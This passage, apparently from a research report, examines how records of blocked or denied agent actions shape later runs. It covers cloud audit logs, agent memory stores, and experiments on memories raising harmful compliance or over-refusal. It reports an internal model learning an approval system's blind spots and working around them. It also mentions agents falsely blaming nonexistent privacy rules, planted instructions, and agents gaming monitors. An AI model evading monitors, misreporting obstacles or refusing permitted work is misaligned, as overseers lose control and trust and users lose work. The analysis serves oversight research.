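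Public discussions are also weak as guidance because strangers can add to them. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog reported that people had filled the agent's blog and repository with text meant to make Claude refuse to continue, and that others had tried to plant instructions there. A run that reads a closed pull request therefore needs to check who wrote each comment, because only some commenters can speak for the project.

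## Audit logs and incident records read by operations agents

When someone blocks an agent's action on a live system, such as restarting a server or applying a migration, the evidence is in cloud audit logs, change requests and incident reports rather than in a closed pull request. Coding agents may never open these records, but operations agents read them routinely because a fault in a running system often begins with a change someone made a few hours earlier.

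### What operations agents do

An operations agent looks for the cause of a fault in running software and, if its owner allows, repairs it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells one called AWS Ops Agent, formerly AWS DevOps Agent. When an alarm goes off or someone files an incident ticket, the agent compares measurements from the live system with recent code changes and deployments, then suggests a cause and a remedy, such as rolling back a deployment.

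Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running. In an example from Microsoft, an alert reports high memory use on a web application. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing for about two hours and that nobody has deployed new code. According to its notes, a restart fixed a similar problem in January, so it proposes another restart, which an engineer can approve or deny.

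Measurements often show that something is wrong without showing what changed. *The Agent that investigates itself*, by Microsoft engineer sanchitmehta (2026), describes an agent investigating a fault in its own service. The share of prompt text that the service could reuse from a cache when calling Claude Opus had fallen from about 70% to 48% in a week. The agent compared the fall with the deployment history and traced it to one pull request, which had changed the order of text in the prompts. An agent needs wide read access to find such causes. AWS warns customers that an agent with too narrow a view may miss causes in the surrounding infrastructure.

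### Default permissions

According to AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*, the AWS agent's minimum read permissions let it search application logs, view the configuration history of resources, and look up events in CloudTrail, the AWS audit log. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, compared nine versions of the default policy and found that the last few only added permissions. Customers had to grant further permissions before the agent could read stored files, database rows or conversations with AWS support.

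Takayama also asked the agent to count events in a table of CloudTrail logs. The query engine scanned about 6.25 GB, but the agent couldn't retrieve the answer because it lacked permission to write the results file. An agent with access to a log may therefore still fail to read it.

Until August 2026, the only changes the AWS agent's built-in tools could make were opening tickets and support cases. On August 25, according to AWS's *What's new*, customers gained the option of letting the agent modify resources. The option is off by default, and an operator must approve every modification. Even with approval, the agent is built to refuse some actions, including deleting resources.

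In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) gave the agent two broken test systems to repair. The agent added a missing network route after Takayama approved it. But it could not restore a deleted firewall rule for a database, because that operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. Nobody had judged the action unsafe, which is also true when a check times out in Claude Code.

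Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels, Reader and Privileged. At both levels, the agent can view resources, query logs and read monitoring data in the resource groups the customer selects. It can also close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, so even a Reader agent can alter some of the records that later runs consult. To change anything else, a Reader agent must ask an administrator to lend it their permissions for one operation. The agent refuses to run delete commands at either level.

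### What these agents remember

The AWS agent's notes are in named memory stores. According to AWS's *DevOps Agent Memories*, the agent starts each session with a list of the stores and their descriptions, and opens files that look relevant. One store has a file for each alarm, listing the causes that earlier investigations found. A second agent updates these files once a day. As of June 2026, AWS deleted any file that had gone two weeks without an update. With that limit, an alarm that fires only during a month-end job would have lost its history by the next time it fired.

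In September 2026, AWS added a store for corrections. When a user submits feedback on a failed investigation, the agent records a lesson, which AWS calls a reflection, for future investigations of the same alarm. A reflection is an explicit trace of an intervention, but it records a correction to the agent's diagnosis, and a refused action might never lead to such a correction.

Azure SRE Agent loads an overview of its environment into every conversation. The overview is about 2,000 characters long and links to longer notes. Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* lists "strategies that failed" among the things the agent records. After a conversation has been inactive for thirty minutes, the agent summarises the symptoms, the steps that worked, the root cause and the pitfalls. When a new problem appears, it looks first at past sessions about the same resource. Nobody has to approve these summaries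 before the agent uses them.

Neither the summaries nor the notes have a category for refused actions, so, like progress files, they can mix denials with technical failures. If the engineer in the 3:47 example had chosen Deny because of a sale, the agent might have listed the restart under pitfalls, as something that didn't work, even though nobody had tried it.

Microsoft's engineers replaced a memory that searched for similar text with files that the agent reads and edits. They found that similarity search missed connections between descriptions of the same fault when the wording was quite different. The team uses timestamps and explicit deprecation notes to manage conflicting and outdated notes, which remain a problem. Lens, a tool for managing server clusters, has an agent that scores its own memories by importance. It deletes low-scoring entries after 30 days and keeps the others indefinitely,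 so a mistaken entry with a high score could mislead later runs for years.

These notes can be checked against an audit log, because the agent normally can't edit the log. The AWS agent also keeps a journal of its reasoning and actions, and AWS says the agent can't change an entry after recording it.

### Records that an intervention leaves

Interventions in a live system leave records in several places. Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, which starts, stops and replaces programs across a group of machines called a cluster. A cluster produces events, which are short notices about what is happening to a program, and audit entries, which record requests to change or inspect the cluster.

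| Record | Default retention | Typical reader | Whether it gives a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access-denied event in CloudTrail | 90 days | Cloud and security engineers | Often identifies the policy, but not its purpose |
| Kubernetes event | One hour | Engineers fixing a fault | Gives a technical cause, such as a failed health check |
| Kubernetes audit entry | None until someone turns auditing on, then as configured | Security staff | Shows who did what, and sometimes why the cluster refused |
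| Failed policy check | Depends on the system that ran it | The developer who made the change | Usually names the rule |
| Rejected change request | Usually until the company archives it | The requester and the approvers | Only if an approver comments |
| Kubernetes rollback | Up to ten old versions | On-call engineers | Blank unless someone fills it in |
| Reviewer's comment in an incident report | Usually until someone deletes it | The whole team | Often, and in the most detail |

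CloudTrail is the easiest of these to rely on because it is on by default. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a searchable record that nobody can alter, covering management events such as creating or deleting a resource. The record does not include commands that a program sends inside a database, so a migration that connected directly to the shop's database would not appear.

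An access-denied event does not always reflect a deliberate prohibition. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* distinguishes explicit denials, where a policy forbids the action, from implicit denials, where no policy allows it. A later run should treat an explicit denial as a rule that someone wrote, but an implicit denial may mean only that nobody thought to grant the permission. In a test by the newsletter AWS Fundamentals, the AWS agent traced a failing order system to a deployment that had left out a needed permission, and the right response was to add it.

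Since January 2026, AWS has included the identifier of the denying policy in many access-denied messages, if the policy belongs to the same account or organisation (AWS, 2026). Before that, engineers saw only the policy's type and had to search for the right one. The identifier sometimes also indicates why the action was blocked, since the identifier of a policy that a customer creates in the AWS permissions service ends with the name the customer chose, which might be "ReleaseFreeze". The identifier of a policy that covers a whole organisation ends with a code instead.

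Kubernetes events describe failures well, but the cluster has normally deleted Monday afternoon's events by Tuesday morning. A company can keep copies by exporting them to a separate log. Audit entries can last much longer, but a cluster that a company sets up itself produces none until an administrator configures auditing. A policy check inside the cluster can refuse a change before it takes effect, usually with a message that names the rule. If auditing is off, that message may survive only in the transcript of the run that received it.

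A rollback shows a later run which version the team went back to. Kubernetes has a field for the cause of each change, but it stays empty unless someone fills it in. Kubernetes also gives the restored version a new number, so the highest-numbered entry in the list can contain older code than the entry before it, and an agent that assumes otherwise will misread the history.

Azure SRE Agent's own log records human decisions more directly. Microsoft lists an event for each proposed action that a person approves or rejects, alongside events for the agent's tool calls and commands. The log goes to Application Insights, Azure's monitoring service, which keeps it for 90 days by default. Microsoft documents no specific field for the reason for a rejection, but every event includes its conversation's identifier, so a reader can find what the agent had proposed and what it did next.

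The agent can query logs in the resource groups it manages, so it could probably read its own log if the customer stored it there. Microsoft's engineers deliberately have their own agent do something similar. Every day it searches the previous 24 hours of its errors, traces the most common ones to the code and proposes fixes for a person to review. Errors fell by more than 80% in two weeks.

### A connection log for human auditors

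NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, keeps a log intended for people. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to audit what an AI coding agent* (2026) explains that OpenShell records every outbound connection an agent attempts. Each entry lists the destination, port, program that made the attempt, and whether it was allowed or denied. A separate history shows which version of the network policy was in force at the time. An auditor who compares the two can often work out which rule blocked a connection, though not why someone wrote that rule.

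OpenShell stores the log in its gateway, which the company hosts and manages, and an operator retrieves it with a command after the session. NVIDIA does not specify whether an agent inside the sandbox can read the log. Keeping it in the gateway makes access less likely, but the agent could still read the entries if the sandbox held a copy or gateway credentials. An administrator can check a particular installation by logging in to a sandbox with the agent's account, running the same command, and looking for local log files.

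If the agent cannot read the log, information about a blocked connection can reach a later run only through a transcript, a note or a person. Suppose an agent could not download a software package on Monday because the policy did not list the package's server. The auditor would see one denied connection in the log and could add the server to the policy. Tuesday's run might have no information except that Monday's agent abandoned the package, and infer that the package was faulty.

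### Putting Monday's records together

In one version of the online shop example, Monday's migration reaches the production database, shop-prod, which runs on AWS. The agent starts the migration as a job in the shop's Kubernetes cluster. The script adds a loyalty tier to the customer table and locks the table while it runs, so customers can't check out. An engineer deletes the job and blocks the agent from changing the database by attaching a policy to its AWS role.

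The agent sees only that its job is gone. It prepares a second attempt and tries to make a backup first, but AWS denies the request. It then files a change request, which a manager rejects. Nobody writes an incident report that day. On Tuesday a new run, with permission to read the logs, receives the same task.

| Monday | What Tuesday's run can find | What it could mean on its own |
|---|---|---|
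| 14:02 | Kubernetes audit entry: the agent creates the job add-loyalty-tier | An ordinary deployment |
| 14:05 | Alarm: checkout errors, with queries waiting on shop-prod | Heavy traffic or a database fault |
| 14:09 | Kubernetes audit entry: an engineer deletes add-loyalty-tier | Routine tidying |
| 14:12 | CloudTrail: the engineer attaches the policy ProdDatabaseFreeze to the agent's role | A planned freeze |
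| 14:15 | CloudTrail: that policy denies the agent a backup of shop-prod | A limit on backups |
| 16:30 | Change request "Add loyalty tier": rejected without comment | A busy week |

Shared names connect these records. The job's name appears in two audit entries, the policy's name links the freeze to the denied backup, and the loyalty tier appears in both the job and the change request. The migration script, which is still in the repository, shows that the job worked on shop-prod, the database in the alarm. The errors began three minutes after the job started, and the engineer deleted the job before imposing the freeze. This sequence suggests that the migration caused the outage and that the engineer stopped it for that reason, though neither is recorded explicitly.

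A rough calculation shows how much the timing adds. Suppose that the checkout alarm goes off twice a week for unrelated reasons. A week has 10,080 minutes, so the chance that an unrelated alarm starts in the ten minutes after a given job is about

2 × 10 / 10,080 = 0.2%.

Suppose also that 1 migration in 20 causes an outage, and that such an outage always sets off the alarm within ten minutes. The chance that this migration caused the alarm is then

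0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.002) = 96%.

Before seeing the alarm, the run would have put the chance at 5%. The result assumes that unrelated alarms are spread evenly over the week. If engineers deploy mostly during busy hours, when alarms are also more common, coincidences will happen more often and the true figure will be lower than this result.

Matching the time is much less useful without matching the resource. If the company has 500 alarms that each go off twice a week, about one will go off by chance in any ten-minute period. An agent that searched all 500 for something near 14:02 would probably find a match even if the migration had done no harm. It should therefore look only at records about the database that the script changes.

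Gaps in the logs can also hide part of the sequence. CloudTrail's event history is separate for each AWS region, and changes to permissions appear under Northern Virginia no matter where the customer's servers are. If the shop's database is in Frankfurt and Tuesday's run searches only that region, it will find the denied backup but miss the record of who imposed the freeze and when. It might then mistake a three-minute-old emergency measure for a long-standing rule. If the company had never turned on Kubernetes auditing, the run would have no record of the job or its deletion, because the cluster's own events would have expired on Monday afternoon.

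### How the records prevent a second outage

The freeze protects the database only while it is in place. An engineer might remove it on Tuesday morning so that a colleague can make an unrelated change. Tuesday's run would then have permission to start the same job, and without the records the agent would have no reason to expect trouble. The job could lock the customer table again and cause another outage.

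The records give the run good reason to test the script before using it in production. The run should test on a copy about as large as the real table and measure how long the lock lasts. With only a few hundred customers, the script would finish almost at once and might not reveal the problem. If the test reproduces the problem, the run can rewrite the script to add an empty column and fill it in small batches.

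The run still has to ask before applying the new script. It can't tell from the logs whether the team objected to the lock, to the time of day or to any agent changing production. The manager rejected the change request without comment, and the removal of the freeze doesn't show that anyone has approved the migration. But the logs let the run ask a much better question. It can send the developer the times of Monday's alarm and the job's deletion, the result of its test and the revised script, and ask who needs to approve it.

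A short incident report would have saved most of this work. If the engineer had written on Monday evening that the script locked the customer table and that the team would accept a version that worked in batches overnight, Tuesday's run could have found both facts in one record. The logs would still be useful for checking the report, since an engineer writing after an outage can also mistake its cause.

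An agent without access to the logs could get some of the same help from another agent. AWS Ops Agent accepts questions from coding agents, so Tuesday's run could ask it about recent problems with shop-prod. If the AWS agent had investigated Monday's alarm, it might answer that a migration had locked the customer table. Whether it mentioned the freeze and the rejected request would depend on how far its investigation had gone beyond the cause of the outage.

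## Experiments on remembered refusals and failures

A run that finds a record of a blocked database migration might test the script more carefully, avoid databases altogether, or ignore the record. The closest experiments load memories of earlier tasks into an agent's context and measure what it does on new tasks. Most of these memories record the agent's own successes, failures and refusals, so applying the results to a monitor's denials takes some inference.

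### Memories of harmless work

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that even ordinary experience can make an agent more willing to do harm. They tested seven models and two memory systems. One system, Agent Workflow Memory, extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of past tasks. The other, ReasoningBank, adds lessons after each new task, including failed ones. Both leave the model's weights unchanged and give the agent the three most relevant memories as it works.

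The agents first built memories from harmless tasks, such as 812 tasks on realistic copies of shops, forums and other websites. They then received harmful requests from separate benchmarks. One of these, BrowserART, has 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser, in categories such as click fraud and fake identities. With Agent Workflow Memory, the share of these tasks that the agent carried out (the attack success rate) rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

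Claude's increase is only six tasks, so it could be due to chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, because the rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, including tests with a simulated household robot.

A longer prompt can also change a model's behaviour, whatever the prompt contains. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues removed ReasoningBank's memories and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table gives attack success rates on BrowserART.

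| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains little of the increase here. It may explain more in the household tests, where longer instructions raised GPT-4o's figure from 21.2% to 23.4%, and memories raised it from 21.2% to 27.9%. The increase from longer instructions was about a third as large as the increase from memories.

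Three annotators read the cases in which memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the agent had applied a sensible procedure where it was dangerous. In one household case, the user asked the agent to put a lit candle in a cabinet. The agent's memories contained advice to activate key components, locate objects and divide the task into steps, and the agent planned to light the candle and put it in the cabinet. The advice was harmless, but none of it covered when to refuse a task.

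Part of the increase reflects the agent's greater skill. In some cases the memories mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so it completed a harmful task that it would otherwise have failed. Such cases made up 9% of Claude's unsafe changes on BrowserART but 39% in the household tests. Attack success rate depends on both willingness and skill, so it helps to examine refusals separately.

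Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured refusals in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and distil strategies from them, then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, while its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the drop.

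*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* appears to contradict these results. In that paper, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven models 400 harmful requests, each after zero to 20 ordinary tasks in the same conversation. Every model became safer as it completed more ordinary tasks. Llama-3.3-70B handled 24% of the harmful requests safely at the start of a conversation and 62% after 20 tasks.

Sun and colleagues kept whole conversations in the context window, including the user's requests, whereas the memories in the other experiments were mostly advice on getting tasks done. Sun and colleagues also tested the parts of a conversation separately. When they kept the earlier requests but blanked out the agent's replies, Llama-3.3-70B handled 75% of harmful requests safely, more than it did with its real replies. Its record of completed work seems to have cancelled some of the benefit of seeing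 the earlier requests. However, the real replies made Qwen3.5-9B safer and made little difference to the two Gemma models.

A saved transcript and a one-line lesson from the same session could therefore have opposite effects on a later run. The transcript includes the user's request and any hesitation by the agent, while the lesson may include only the method that worked.

### Memories of refusals

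Agents in real use also receive harmful requests, and may remember refusing them. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience in each environment and controlled which memories of those tasks the agents kept: only refusals, only completions, or a mixture. They then tested the agents on other harmful and harmless tasks.

On web tasks, GPT-4o complied with harmful requests steadily more often when its memory contained completed harmful tasks. Memories of refusals prevented much of this increase, even when mixed with memories of compliance, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen models showed the same trade-off in the household tests, where results with mixed memories fell between those with only refusals and those with only compliance. Zhao and colleagues plot these results as curves over time without exact figures, so the size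 of the trade-off is less clear than its direction.

The paper interprets the lost tasks as a sign of over-refusal, in which an agent refuses harmless requests. But the agent may instead have tried the tasks and failed, because it retrieves only three memories at a time and a remembered refusal can take the place of a useful procedure. Counting refusals separately from failed attempts would distinguish the two explanations.

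A monitor's denial shows that the agent tried to act and the monitor stopped it, whereas in this experiment's remembered refusals the agent decided not to act. The transcript of a denial therefore contains an example of attempting the action as well as a warning against it. If a summary keeps the command but drops the denial, the later run sees only the attempt.

Second, Zhao and colleagues stored refusals of requests that really were harmful, and even these correct refusals came with a loss of useful work. Most of a company's stored denials may be false alarms, as the estimate for Claude Code showed. Memories of those denials would probably reduce useful work more and prevent less harm, because many would warn against actions that the user wanted.

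### Feedback that punishes caution

Users' reactions can also teach an agent to be less careful. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 108 questions on subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and 83 tool-use tasks. Each agent had a store of correct and misleading memories. It went through three rounds of related requests, and its response in each round became a new memory. In some tests, a simulated user criticised safe responses that had drawbacks and praised risky shortcuts.

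Across nine models and both kinds of task, agents behaved unsafely in an average of about 80% of third-round cases without this feedback and 88% with it. The effect on GPT-5 was larger in the question-answering tests. It behaved unsafely in 49% of first-round cases in both conditions, but in the third round the rate was 59% without the feedback and 78% with it.

Xie and colleagues also stress that behaviour worsened from round to round. This is weaker evidence for an effect of memory, because some of the worsening also happened without it. In the tool tasks, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate rose over three rounds from 78% to 89% without memory and from 77% to 89% with it. The later tasks seem to have been harder, so comparing conditions within the same round is more reliable.

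A single reward may be enough to change an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, testing it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. This was one simulation with few test queries, so it shows that an abrupt change can happen but not how often.

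The same could happen after an intervention. Suppose Tuesday's agent stops to ask about the production migration, and the developer, in a hurry, replies, "Stop asking and get on with it." Claude Code's memory has a category for users' corrections but none for a monitor's denials, so the agent may be more likely to save the complaint than to save Monday's block. A later run would then learn that this developer dislikes questions, but not why the earlier agent had asked one.

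In question-answering with feedback, correcting memories helped more than warning agents about them. In the third round, safety instructions lowered GPT-5's unsafe rate from 78% to 65%, and adding a tool for correcting misleading memories lowered it further, to 46%. Agents in this test could also search the web, which may account for some of the improvement. In the tool tasks, where they had no web search, GPT-5's unsafe rate was 87% with neither measure, 77% with the instructions and 74% with both.

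### How a mistaken rule comes back

Deleting a mistaken memory may not remove its effects, because the runs that followed it leave their own records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a process they call error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A mistaken rule in memory shapes what an agent does in a run, the harness saves a record of that run, and a model later derives the same rule from the record.

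In their notation, an agent starting task k has a store of earlier runs,

M_k = {(τ_j, e_j, y_j) : j < k},

where τ_j is a task, e_j is the record of what the agent did, and y_j is the outcome. A model derives a rule s from a selection H of these runs:

s = φ(H).

Error reproduction is the path

s_old → e_j → H → s_new.

The model can derive the new rule even if someone deleted the old one weeks earlier, because M_k still contains the runs that followed the old rule.

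Wang and colleagues break the probability of this into three parts. Let q be the chance that the selected runs include one in which the agent had a faulty rule in its context. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then faulty too, and η the chance that the system keeps such a rule. The probability that one attempt at deriving a rule stores a faulty one by this path is

q × α × η.

With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the result is 18%. If these values stayed the same and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one such rule in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. Wang and colleagues make no such long-run claim, because maintenance can lower any of the three values. For example, excluding runs that followed a known bad rule would make q zero, and a reviewer who rejected bad rules before storage would lower η.

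### Stored runs compared with stored rules

Wang and colleagues propose keeping records of runs but discarding the rules derived from them, a design they call Anti-Persistence. For each new task, the system retrieves similar runs and chooses how to use them. It can show them to the agent directly, extract actions to imitate, or outline a strategy. It can also use failed runs to write warnings of the form "do NOT do X because Y". The agent uses this guidance once, and the system then deletes it.

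They tested the design on text-based household, shopping and science tasks, with three open-weight models and ten rounds of memory updates. The table shows average success across the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent keeps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory | 41% |
| Derived rules | 49.0% |
| Derived rules and records of runs | 49.3% |
| Records of runs | 53.5% |
| Records of runs, with rules discarded after use | 59.9% |

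Rules were better than no memory, but adding them to the records lowered success by about four points. The top result also depends on the system's method of choosing how to use each set of runs, so it does not isolate the effect of discarding rules.

In a narrower comparison, Wang and colleagues let agents use the same kind of derived guidance, then either stored or discarded it. Discarding it gave better results in all four settings tested, by 3 to 28 points. The largest difference was for Llama-4-Scout, which completed 54.7% of household tasks when the guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was stored. It completed 29.3% without any memory, so storing the guidance did not help there.

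These results show that stored rules can do harm, but not that error reproduction causes it. An agent might instead reuse a bad rule or apply a good one to the wrong task. To get more direct evidence, Wang and colleagues marked a rule as suspect if agents did at least five points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules descended from suspect ones were more often suspect themselves. Task difficulty could also explain this pattern, because a rule that agents retrieve mainly for difficult tasks would look bad, and so would later rules derived from those tasks.

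In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent correct or deliberately wrong rules for 30 tasks involving everyday apps. The agent completed 40% of the tasks with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with wrong rules, so it completed about one fewer task with wrong rules than with none. The researchers did not test whether the wrong rules reappeared in new rules.

Repeated rewriting can damage even correct lessons. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model then kept notes on the puzzles, updating the notes after each puzzle with the correct solution available. After repeated updates, its accuracy on the same puzzles was about 54%. When it instead wrote notes from the whole set in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 100%, so the drop came from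 the repeated rewriting rather than from faulty evidence.

According to Zhang and colleagues, one cause is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. A rule such as "no production migrations until the release" could lose its time limit this way, even if the first agent recorded it accurately.

More capable models do not avoid the problem entirely. In a longer test, agents fully controlled their own memory. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of puzzles without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so it kept some of the benefit.

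### A false alarm remembered as a prohibition

These experiments on rules all measure task success, and none involves a monitor. The following application of error reproduction to a mistaken denial is therefore an inference rather than a finding.

Suppose that on Monday a monitor mistakenly blocks an agent from uploading a sales report to the company's own storage. The agent writes in its notes, "Uploads to company storage are forbidden." On Tuesday a new run reads the note, saves its report on the developer's machine instead, and finishes the task. Several more runs do the same.

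On Friday the developer notices the note and deletes it. The next time the agent reviews its past work, it finds a series of successful runs that all saved reports locally, and writes a new rule, "Save reports locally." The rule came from a false alarm about one upload, but it doesn't mention the monitor or a ban. It looks like the team's usual practice, so the developer has less reason to question it.

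A mistaken prohibition may last longer than other mistaken rules because later runs avoid the harmless action it forbids, so they produce no evidence that the action would have worked. Runs that follow a wrong command, by contrast, tend to fail, and those failures are evidence against the rule. Runs that obey a mistaken prohibition may still count as successes, even if their method is slower or leaves colleagues without the report. The test that Wang and colleagues used to mark suspect rules would miss such a prohibition unless it lowered the success rate.

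Discarding derived rules would remove the general statement that uploads are forbidden, but the mistaken denial would still be in Monday's transcript. A system that wrote warnings from failed runs could read that denial and produce the same warning for each new upload. It would at least work from the original record, which might also show that the user approved the upload a minute later. Once the harness deleted the transcript, the system could no longer produce new warnings from the denial, though later runs that had avoided uploads could still influence the agent.

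Another approach is to keep each lesson but link it to the run it came from. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary of the original run and to its full record. The agent's instructions encourage it to follow these links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson, or comes from a failed run.

Lee and colleagues first examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A model acting as judge attributed 52% of these failures to a memory that the agent had followed. The most common fault was that the memory was wrong, which happened in 70 cases. In another 41 cases, the memory was valid but did not apply to the task.

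With links, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks that it usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% when it had the same lessons without links. Rerunning the agent without memory gave a rate of 9.7%, so much of this kind of failure is random. Average success was also higher with links, at 90.2% compared with 87.0%. The agent opened an earlier run in 22% of its attempts at easy text-based tasks and 44% of its attempts at hard ones.

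In the sales report example, a link from Monday's note to the transcript would let a later run check whether the monitor had cited a company policy or an unfamiliar destination. The link would stop working if the transcript were deleted as usual. The agent might also see no reason to follow the link if the note stated confidently that there was a ban. The instruction to check the source of any lesson from a failed run would help with Monday's note, but not with Friday's, which came from successful runs.

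### What a direct test would need

A brief search found no published experiment that measures how a later run's behaviour changes when it comes across evidence of an earlier intervention. Related work has a similar gap. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew on 683 papers about agents that store and reuse experience. They found much more work on what agents store and retrieve than on repairing entries derived from a bad memory. Few studies tested whether a problem returned after the agent resumed learning.

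A direct test could give the same tasks to new runs that differ only in what an earlier run left behind. One group would find nothing, and a second would find unrelated text of the same length. Others would find a bare denial, a denial with its reason, or a denial that the user later overrode. All tasks should call for the denied action, but it should be harmful in some, and harmless and wanted by the user in others. Researchers would count how often runs attempted the action, avoided it or asked the user first. They could repeat the test after the agent had rewritten its notes several times, and again after someone had deleted the original denial, to see whether the denial still affected new runs.

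Some of the effects may be small, so a study needs enough tasks to detect them. To reliably detect a change like Claude's on BrowserART, from 17% to 23%, a simple comparison of two separate groups would need about 700 harmful tasks in each. About 50 harmless tasks in each group would be enough to detect a large rise in over-refusal, for example from 0% to 15%. A small study could therefore find that remembered denials make an agent refuse far too many harmless tasks and still miss a modest change in how often it does harm.

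## What later runs should be allowed to read

Companies that run agents already have to decide who can read records of agents' blocked actions, although no published experiment shows how those records affect later runs. Companies could remove the history altogether, as benchmark designers do, but agents need much of it for ordinary work, so the dispute is mostly about how much of each intervention to show later runs.

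### The case for showing the reason

An agent that knows why a monitor stopped it can fix the problem instead of repeating the act. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested this within single runs, using a monitor verified in the proof-checking language Lean. Some agents received only a denial, and others also received feedback about what was missing, such as the user's confirmation. Across five models, feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, attempted each denied action about 1.9 times without feedback and 1.4 times with it.

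Agents with feedback also recovered from 9.1% of denied actions by meeting the requirement and then repeating the call, compared with 5.5% without feedback. The share of tasks completed rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. Feedback clearly reduced pointless repetition, but the evidence that it helped agents finish their work is weaker.

OpenAI's results look better. When its reviewer denies an action and explains why, Codex finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The figure counts both safer alternatives and the original action, and there is no comparison with denials that give no reason.

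Giving reasons for denials also makes false positives easier to fix. If the developer can see that the monitor blocked an action because it didn't recognise a storage address, they know what to add to the settings. Without a reason, the agent has to guess, and may guess wrong. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes agents that receive an empty result from a faulty tool and tell the user that a privacy rule or missing authorisation prevented the lookup, when no such rule exists. A later run that finds an unexplained gap in the records could make the same mistake.

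Letting agents and auditors read the same record also makes agents easier to oversee. An auditor who wonders why a run avoided the database can check exactly what that run read. If agents get a shortened version, the auditor has to compare two accounts, and a mistake in the shortened one could mislead many runs before anyone notices.

### What a detailed verdict can teach

The case against detailed records is that an agent may learn from a verdict what the monitor notices instead of why the rule exists. In the online shop example, the rule exists so that customers can keep using the shop, but the monitor's reasoning might mention only the command's suspicious features. An agent that learned only those features could write an equally dangerous migration that the monitor allows, without meaning to deceive anyone. Trębacz and colleagues note that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure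 to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

The newsletter writer thezvi argues that a sufficiently advanced system will learn to avoid being flagged if it can see what gets flagged and has enough attempts without consequences. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model built for long tasks learned an approval system's blind spots and worked around them to reach its goals. The model did this within runs, not across them, so the report is only indirect evidence about stored verdicts.

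However, stored verdicts could weaken a protection that works within a run. According to OpenAI, Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Stopping after repeated denials is partly meant to make the agent less likely to game the reviewer. A folder of old reviews may contain many more verdicts than one run could collect before being interrupted, and a later run can read them without being denied anything.

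Naming the rule reveals much less. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's default policy, and Claude Code prints its classifier's default rules on request, so an agent could learn those rules without reading any trace. A collection of verdicts also shows how the monitor applies the rules to particular commands, including where it makes mistakes. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether later runs should be allowed to read the monitor's reasoning.

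What a later run should be allowed to read also depends on what kind of agent is reading. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous: it is too eager to help, it misjudges the effects, it follows instructions that an attacker planted, or it has a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see the last of these in practice. Explaining why an action was blocked helps an agent that misjudged the effects, but it also helps an attacker who has taken control of the agent. An overeager agent could use the explanation to correct its course or to get around the block.

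Supporters of readable records can reply that a monitor is fragile if it works only while its reasoning stays secret. OpenAI responded to its internal model's behaviour with a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. Users can now see the monitor's interventions and let the work continue after a false alarm, but OpenAI announced no change in what the agent can read.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

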